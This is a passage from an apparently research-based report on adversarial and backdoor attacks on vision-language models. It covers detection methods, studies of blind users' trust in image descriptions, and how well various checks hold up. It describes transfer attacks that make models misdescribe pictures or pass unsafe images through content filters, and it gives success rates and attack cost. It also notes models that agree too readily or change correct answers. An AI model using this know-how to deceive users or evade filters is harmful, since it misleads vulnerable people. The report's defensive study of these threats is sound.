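Asking the model to admit doubt works poorly too. In *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added the option "None of the above" to questions that tend to cause ordinary hallucinations. Qwen2.5-VL chose it 0.27% of the time and InternVL2.5 never did, although each answered more than a quarter of such questions wrongly. When told to choose it if unsure, Qwen2.5-VL did so less than 5% of the time and InternVL2.5 less than 1%.

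The researchers' own method reads uncertainty from the numbers inside the model just before it selects a word. It treats each number, or feature, as evidence for some possible outputs and against others. If e_ij is the weight of evidence that feature i gives to output j, the totals for and against that output are

e_j⁺ = Σ_i max(0, e_ij) and e_j⁻ = Σ_i max(0, −e_ij)

From these totals the method calculates two scores:

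conflict = Σ_j η_j⁺ · η_j⁻

ignorance = Σ_j exp( −e_j⁻ )

Here η_j⁺ and η_j⁻ are the evidence for and against output j, rescaled between 0 and 1. Conflict is high when there is strong evidence both for and against the same output, and ignorance is high when there is little evidence against any output. The program averages each score over the words of the answer.

A simplified case with two sources of evidence shows the difference between conflict and ignorance. Suppose one source gives 0.6 to "cat" and 0.2 to "dog", leaving 0.2 undecided, and the other gives 0.1 to "cat" and 0.8 to "dog". Their conflict is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.50. If the second source instead gave 0.3 to "cat" and 0.2 to "dog", the conflict would fall to 0.18, but that source would leave 0.5 undecided, which counts as ignorance.

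Huang and colleagues tested the scores on four small open models. They report the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Measure of uncertainty | Ordinary hallucination tests | Altered images |
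|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 0.761 | 0.836 |
| Ignorance | 0.657 | 0.861 |
| Spread of word probabilities | 0.742 | 0.674 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.624 | 0.650 |
| Spread of meanings among ten answers | 0.629 | 0.636 |

Repeated sampling did poorly in both columns, while conflict and ignorance did best on the altered images. But every picture in the last column had been altered, so the scores show which alterations misled the model, not whether a picture had been altered.

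The evidence that the method can tell attacks from ordinary hallucinations is weaker. Huang and colleagues plotted the scores for four kinds of failure and found that altered images stood out most, but only in certain layers of the model. They give no error rate for this separation. Some of it could also come from the questions, because the altered images were paired with questions such as whether the picture showed a named thing, while the hallucination tests used other pictures and included questions about relations between objects.

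The attacks were also untargeted. They pushed the encoder's output as far as possible from its original value, which may leave the model with features that support no particular answer. A targeted attack tries to reproduce the features of an ordinary picture. In Sabour and colleagues' experiments, most altered images had the same nearest neighbours as their targets, and such a close match might produce little conflict or ignorance. A partial match might be easier to detect, since evidence for both dog and cat could show up as conflict. Testing the method on semantic fusions would be a good way to find out.

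The averages also combine tests with very different results. The conflict score's AUROC averaged 0.886 for ordinary errors about objects but was only 0.571, close to guessing, for errors about relations. On the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B, conflict scored 0.759 on altered images, slightly below the simple spread of word probabilities at 0.766. A detector designed to catch attempts to break content rules did better than either, at 0.823.

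The method adds almost no computing time. Calculating conflict took less than a thousandth of a second per example, whereas generating one answer took about a tenth of a second and sampling ten took nearly a second. The method doesn't change the model's answers, so its drawback on clean images is that it flags some correct answers for rejection or further checking. It also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which customers of commercial services don't have.

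### Finding a backdoored model

When the falsehood comes from a backdoor, a developer can test the model before anyone uses it. HalluProbe, the detector by Guo and colleagues, looks for a word that the model is too ready to produce. It turns visual contrastive decoding around:

amplified score(y) = (1 + λ) · score(y | noisy copy) − λ · score(y | picture)

This favours words that owe their score to the language prior. The program has the model describe 100 ordinary photographs twice, once with the amplified scores and once with the usual correction, and collects the words that appear only in the amplified descriptions. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two most common words in that collection, the detection score is

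S = p₁ − p₂

The gap should be small for an unpoisoned model. In the main tests, the attacker had trained the models to replace "person" with "dog" whenever a trigger appeared. Even with no trigger in the image, the amplified descriptions replaced a skier and a tennis player with dogs.

The researchers tried six backdoor attacks on three open models. HalluProbe flagged 405 of 432 poisoned models, or 94%. It did worst when the trigger was a shift in the picture's colours, flagging 61 of 72. It also wrongly flagged 5 of the 72 unpoisoned models, or 7%, though with so few models the true rate could be from about 3% to 15%.

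In one test on LLaVA-NeXT, removing the amplified description cut accuracy from 97.9% to 60.4%, and removing the corrected one cut it to 72.9%. The researchers set the detection threshold using one kind of attack on one model and kept it for all the others, so they are less likely to have tuned the result to each case. Detection also worked when they planted other substitutions, such as "horse" for "cat".

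HalluProbe needs the model's weights, so it suits developers who download models. The researchers discuss poisoned examples whose captions look correct, as in *CBV*, but didn't test the detector on them. Half the models in each test were poisoned, a much larger share than a developer is likely to encounter in practice. When poisoned models are rarer, a larger share of the detector's alarms are false.

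### How many alarms would be real

Suppose a company checks 10,000 photographs, of which 10 have been altered to deceive its model. Its detector catches 90% of altered photographs and wrongly flags 5% of the others. These are assumed figures, since none of the studies above reports a false-alarm rate for detecting altered photographs. If p is the share of altered photographs, d the share of those that the detector catches and f the false-alarm rate, then

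share of alarms that are real = p·d / ( p·d + (1 − p)·f )

The detector catches 9 of the 10 altered photographs and wrongly flags about 500 of the 9,990 unaltered ones, so only about one alarm in 57 is correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%.

The assumed detector is also probably better than the methods of Huang and colleagues. Their best average AUROC on altered images was 0.861. If the scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC would catch only about 46% of the wrong answers at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

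Alarms are more likely to be real where people have something to gain by altering images. If 5% of the pet photographs that tenants submit were altered, the assumed detector would flag 450 altered and 475 unaltered photographs out of every 10,000, so nearly half its alarms would be real. A landlord could reasonably look at each flagged photograph, but accusing the tenants who sent them would be a mistake, because just over half would have done nothing wrong.

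What counts as a false alarm also depends on what the user wants to know. An uncertainty score may flag an unaltered photograph because the model has mistaken a dog for a cat. Someone investigating fraud would consider this a false alarm, but it is a useful warning for someone who only wants to know which animal is in the picture.

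## Studies of people who rely on image descriptions

The harm a targeted hallucination can do depends partly on how readily people believe image descriptions and how well they can check them. A blind person who doubts a description has to check it without looking at the image. A sighted person can look, but may not if they are using the model to save time.

### Trust in daily use

For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app that described photographs and answered questions about them. The app ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and worked much like Be My AI and Seeing AI, which many blind people already use. Each participant used it for two weeks in late 2024. They produced 551 diary entries in total, each with a photograph, the model's description and any conversation that followed.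 In 446 entries, they also rated how much they trusted the information.

Mean trust was 3.76 on a five-point scale, where 4 meant "trustworthy". An early report on the same study, *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues, 2025), gave a mean of 3.75, based on only 60 entries from six participants.

The model's first descriptions mostly deserved this trust, since 91.8% of them contained nothing false. It did much worse on follow-up questions. Of the 549 that were answerable from the photograph, it got 56.6% right, and 22.2% of its answers contained false information, rising to 34.6% for questions about text or graphics. Many of these errors were hard to notice, because a wrong medicine dose or cooking time sounds as plausible as the right one. The model tended to answer confidently even when text was unreadable.

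Participants gave one of the two lowest trust scores to only 26 of the 446 rated entries, typically when they could check the answer at once. One participant asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould on it. The model answered that it had none, but a friend nearby could see the mould. Trust seems to fall when users catch an error, so a falsehood they can't catch would leave their trust intact. Another participant gradually stopped checking answers elsewhere because the model kept being right. An attacker's altered picture would reach such a person after a long run of accurate descriptions.

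Trust also appears to rise as models improve. The same team's earlier study, of an app with an older captioning system, found mean trust of 2.43 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.07 in the newer study when converted to that scale. Current models make fewer simple mistakes than GPT-4o did, so their users probably have more reason to trust them and fewer occasions to practise checking. The newer study can't show how beginners behave, because every participant had experience with such apps. The researchers had told participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone, but some still used it to identify medicines and confirm doses.

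### How many errors people notice

Trust matters less if people can tell when a description is wrong. Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, tested this with 12 blind and low-vision people in their own homes. Each participant picked up and photographed 15 packaged products one at a time, using a phone app, and decided whether the name the app gave was right. They then repeated the task with the products in a different order. The app used an older image classifier, not a multimodal language model, and gave only a product name or "Don't know".

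The app named the wrong product in about 24% of attempts. On average, participants noticed 49% of these errors, and they did not do significantly better in the second round. They rarely rejected correct names (fewer than one per participant). The averages imply that about 14% of the names they accepted were wrong.

Participants were holding the products, which should have made errors easier to notice. Hong and Kacorri attribute the low rate of noticing errors partly to products that feel alike, such as cans of Coca-Cola and Diet Coke. Someone who receives a picture in a message can't feel the object at all. But a multimodal model gives a longer description, which may contain inconsistencies that help reveal an error. These would help less with a semantic fusion, because its details fit together.

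Before the task, Hong and Kacorri interviewed the participants about the apps they regularly used. In 9 of 20 participant-app pairs, the participant never checked the app's results. Some trusted the app, and others said they would easily notice a mistake. The experiment used a different app, but it suggests that the second group may have been too confident.

### Blaming the photograph

People who do notice an error may misjudge its cause. In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six blind and low-vision people for about an hour each. When an app made a minor mistake, participants often blamed their own lighting, distance or camera angle. One described the problem as "garbage in, garbage out". Six interviews are too few to show how common this attitude is.

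The participants had some reason to blame their photographs. Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, tested four models on 1,859 photographs of household products taken by blind and low-vision people. The best model, GPT-4.1, identified 98% of the products in photographs without flaws. Its accuracy fell to 75% in photographs with flaws such as blur, poor framing or rotation, and to 69% in those with more than one flaw. But sighted people could recognise the products in some photographs that all four models got wrong, so poor photographs are only part of the explanation.

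Someone who blames a wrong description on a blurred photograph will take another, which is often the right response. But this habit also makes them less likely to suspect the model, and even less likely to suspect that someone caused the error deliberately. People who receive a picture from someone else might also blame the sender's camera work.

### Comparing several descriptions

In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tried to help users spot errors by showing them how descriptions of the same picture differ. They chose nine pictures that models were likely to describe inconsistently, including charts, blurred photographs and a picture of an outfit. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each described every picture three times.

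Fifteen blind and low-vision people then had up to four minutes per picture to point out claims that seemed false, speculative or a matter of opinion. They received one description for some pictures, a list of all nine for others, and a combined description with a summary of where the models agreed and disagreed for the rest.

| What participants received | Claims flagged per picture | Perceived reliability, from 1 to 7 |
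|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 5.78 |
| List of nine descriptions | 2.24 | 4.76 |
| Combined description and summary | 2.62 | 3.93 |

Most of the extra suspicion was justified. With the summary, participants flagged 118 claims, and the researchers judged 91 of them to be false or speculative. These counts don't measure what share of all the errors participants caught. The method might help less with ordinary pictures, because models disagree about them less often.

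Disagreement was the reason for 112 of the 118 flags. Participants who had only one description had to judge it by its wording and detail. One considered a chart description very reliable because it contained no tentative language, although it was among the least accurate.

Agreement among the models had the opposite effect, and one participant felt "pretty secure" about the points they shared. This is reasonable when models make different mistakes, but an attacker's falsehood could appear in all nine descriptions, and the summary would then list it as a point of agreement. Transfer attacks convey a picture's main subject better than its details. For the photograph of the dog, the models might agree that there is a cat but disagree about the sofa or the wallpaper, leading the user to doubt those details instead of the cat.

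These studies show how people respond to ordinary errors, not to descriptions induced by an attack. The effect of a targeted hallucination on users therefore has to be inferred by combining these studies with the attack experiments. Every participant was blind or had low vision, so the results may not apply to sighted people who ask a chatbot whether a picture is genuine. Sighted people would notice at once if the model called a dog a cat, but they might believe a false answer about where someone took the photograph.

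### Which checks still work

The table compares the usual checks for an ordinary error and for a picture that someone else has altered and sent.

| Check | Ordinary error | Altered picture from someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same question again | Can expose a guess | Rarely helps, because the picture is the same |
| Ask "Are you sure?" | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Rephrase the question | Sometimes helps | Helps mainly if the attacker prepared for one question |
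| Take another photograph | Helps with blur or poor framing | Not possible |
| Use touch or scan a barcode | Helps if the object is at hand | Not possible |
| Ask a second model | Helps if the models make different mistakes | Often fails |
| Ask a sighted person | Usually works | Usually works, because the person sees the real content |

The people Sakib and colleagues interviewed already used several of these checks. One scanned a product's barcode before asking the model what the product was. Another took three or four photographs from different angles and believed the answer if the model gave it three times.

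If the user has the object in hand, taking new photographs is a good defence against altered pixels, because the attacker's changes are only in the old image file. New photographs wouldn't help if someone had put a misleading label on the object or poisoned the model's training data.

When a picture comes from a message or a website, the user has no object to photograph. Asking the sender for another picture helps little, because the sender can alter that one too. A screenshot would probably copy much of the alteration.

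How often this matters depends on what people use the models for. In the diary study, participants took photographs within the app, and about two thirds of the entries came from homes, so they could have retaken many of the pictures. Chen and colleagues instead let participants choose which pictures to try on the system. Of the 18 they chose, 14 concerned high-stakes matters, including online shopping, a share price and the path of a tornado, and pictures like these often come from someone else.

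Questioning the model is a weaker check. When one interviewee asked, "Are you sure that's a red shirt?", the model apologised and changed its answer to maroon. But models can also agree too readily, as Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*. They observed eight blind or visually impaired people using ChatGPT's live video mode to identify objects and find landmarks indoors and outdoors, and the model sometimes confirmed things that were false. The same tendency to agree could make a model abandon a correct answer, so a changed answer isn't much better evidence than a confirmation.

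Rephrasing a question works against attacks fitted to that single question, but it helps less when the attacker has made the whole picture resemble another one. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, altered photographs in this way, using open encoders and a perturbation budget of 16/255. In one example, a single altered image made six commercial models describe a market scene and answer questions as if that scene were in the picture.

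In a broader test, Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models questions about photographs from a set of 300. Average accuracy was 60.7% on the original photographs and 16.1% on the altered ones. More specific questions about the altered photographs therefore seldom got correct answers. The test counted wrong answers but not how many of them matched the attacker's target.

A question about what the picture actually shows, such as whether there is a dog, may reveal more. The landlord would naturally ask it, but a blind person who receives a picture usually doesn't know what the falsehood might be hiding and so can't ask about it. Even if the model mentioned the dog, they might take it for a second animal.

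Help from a sighted person is the best of these checks against altered pixels, because a person who looks at the photograph sees a dog, but some people avoid this help for private material. Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people who used AI to describe images. At least once a week, half of them used services that connect them with a sighted person to identify products. Yet more than half said they would use only AI when personal privacy mattered most. They might therefore go without sighted help for a medical photograph or a bank letter, which would make an attack harder to detect.

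### Asking a second model

A second model is private and quick, but how much it helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. In the transfer tests by Jia and colleagues, the newest attack succeeded on 75.6% of 1,000 image pairs with Claude Opus 5 and on 81.2% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. If both models saw the same altered images, these two figures set a minimum for how often the attack deceived both:

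P(both) ≥ P(Claude) + P(Gemini) − 1 = 0.756 + 0.812 − 1 = 0.568

The attack failed on 244 images with Claude and on 188 with Gemini. If both models were tested on the same 1,000 images, then even with no overlap between those failures, it failed with at least one model on at most 432 images and succeeded with both on at least 568. That assumption is reasonable because the researchers made the images with open encoders and didn't need a separate version for each commercial model.

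The true number is between 568 and 756. It would be about 614 if success with one model were independent of success with the other. It is probably higher, because an image that conveys the target clearly should tend to work on both.

A user who checks a false answer with a second model may often get the same answer again. At least 568 (75%) of the 756 images that deceived Claude also deceived Gemini, and at least 70% of the images that deceived Gemini also deceived Claude. The judge accepted loose matches, so the two models could still disagree about details.

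Independent errors behave very differently. Suppose someone has used this attack to alter 100 of the 10,000 pictures a user receives. Suppose also that each model misdescribes 5% of the unaltered pictures and that the two models' errors are independent. These figures are invented, except for the attack's success rates.

| Pictures | First model (Claude) wrong | Both models wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 unaltered | 495 | About 25 |
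| 100 altered | About 76 | At least 57 |

The second model catches 95% of the ordinary errors but at most a quarter of the induced ones. Before the check, ordinary errors outnumber induced falsehoods by more than six to one. After it, most of the remaining falsehoods are induced, although only 1% of the pictures were altered. The check gives the user more reason to trust the answers overall, but it protects them much less against deliberate deception than against ordinary errors.

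In practice, different models' errors are not fully independent. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, 15 of 18 models failed the same spatial question, so checking with a second model would expose fewer ordinary errors than the table suggests. The user would be falsely reassured only if both models made the same error.

The choice of second model matters too. The attack succeeded on only 55.7% of the pairs with GPT-5.6 Luna, so it must have succeeded against both GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5 on at least 31.3% of the images. A Claude user who asked GPT-5.6 Luna for a second opinion would be more likely to find a disagreement, which would be a useful warning but wouldn't show which model was right.

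Asking a third model helps further but may still not be enough. Nie and colleagues report attack success rates of 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. If all three received the same images, at least 39.7% of the images worked on every model, or about 51% if the successes were independent. These rates are averages over all the images the researchers made, and an attacker could send only those that worked on all three.

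### Cheaper ways to deceive

Altering a picture's pixels to mislead a model is a poor choice for much ordinary fraud, because there are often easier ways to deceive someone about a picture. The tenant with a dog could send a photograph of a friend's cat, or use an image editor to replace the dog with a cat. Either picture would also deceive a landlord who looked at it, whereas the version altered to mislead a model still shows a dog to anyone who opens the file. If the recipient takes the sender's word for what a picture shows, a false caption is enough.

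The objection is weaker when the recipient uses a model to check the sender's claim. A blind person may ask for a description because they don't want to rely on a caption. If the picture has been altered to mislead the model, the description seems independent but supports the sender's story. An ordinary photo edit could do the same, but a sighted friend might notice a clumsy edit or know what the scene really looked like.

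The objection fails when the deceiver needs people to see the real content. Someone who posts a forbidden picture wants viewers to see it and the website's automatic filter to miss it. A false caption wouldn't hide the picture from a filter that examines images, and editing out the forbidden content would hide it from viewers too. Nie and colleagues tested this case with unsafe pictures in four categories, including violence and illegal activity. GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3% of the pictures as unsafe before they were altered and 9.1% afterwards. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. The models supported their mistaken decisions with harmless descriptions, such as a decorated kitchen in place of a violent scene.

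An altered picture can also give the deceiver an excuse. Suppose an online seller posts a photograph of a torn jacket, altered so that models describe the jacket as undamaged. If a blind buyer complains, the seller can point out that the photograph clearly shows the tear and blame the buyer's app. A false caption or a photograph retouched to hide the tear would offer no such defence. This deception would be difficult with published transfer attacks, which are better at replacing a picture's main subject than at hiding a small detail.

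The time and equipment needed for the attack may not deter many people. The program that Nie and colleagues used took about four minutes per image on a single consumer graphics card. Using such a program takes more skill than writing a caption, but a deceiver who sends the same picture to thousands of people needs to alter it only once.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

These studies show that an altered picture can be used to deceive a person, but not whether anyone has done this outside an experiment. In the attack papers, researchers tested pictures they had altered themselves, and the user studies recorded ordinary errors. The browser test by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy came closer to everyday use, but they knew what the pictures really showed.

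A real attack would be hard to recognise. A victim who can't see the picture may never learn that the description was false, and one who does would probably assume the model had made an ordinary mistake. An investigator would need the image file, preferably with the unaltered original, and would have to show that the alteration caused the false answer. A lack of reported cases would therefore be only weak evidence that nobody has tried such an attack.
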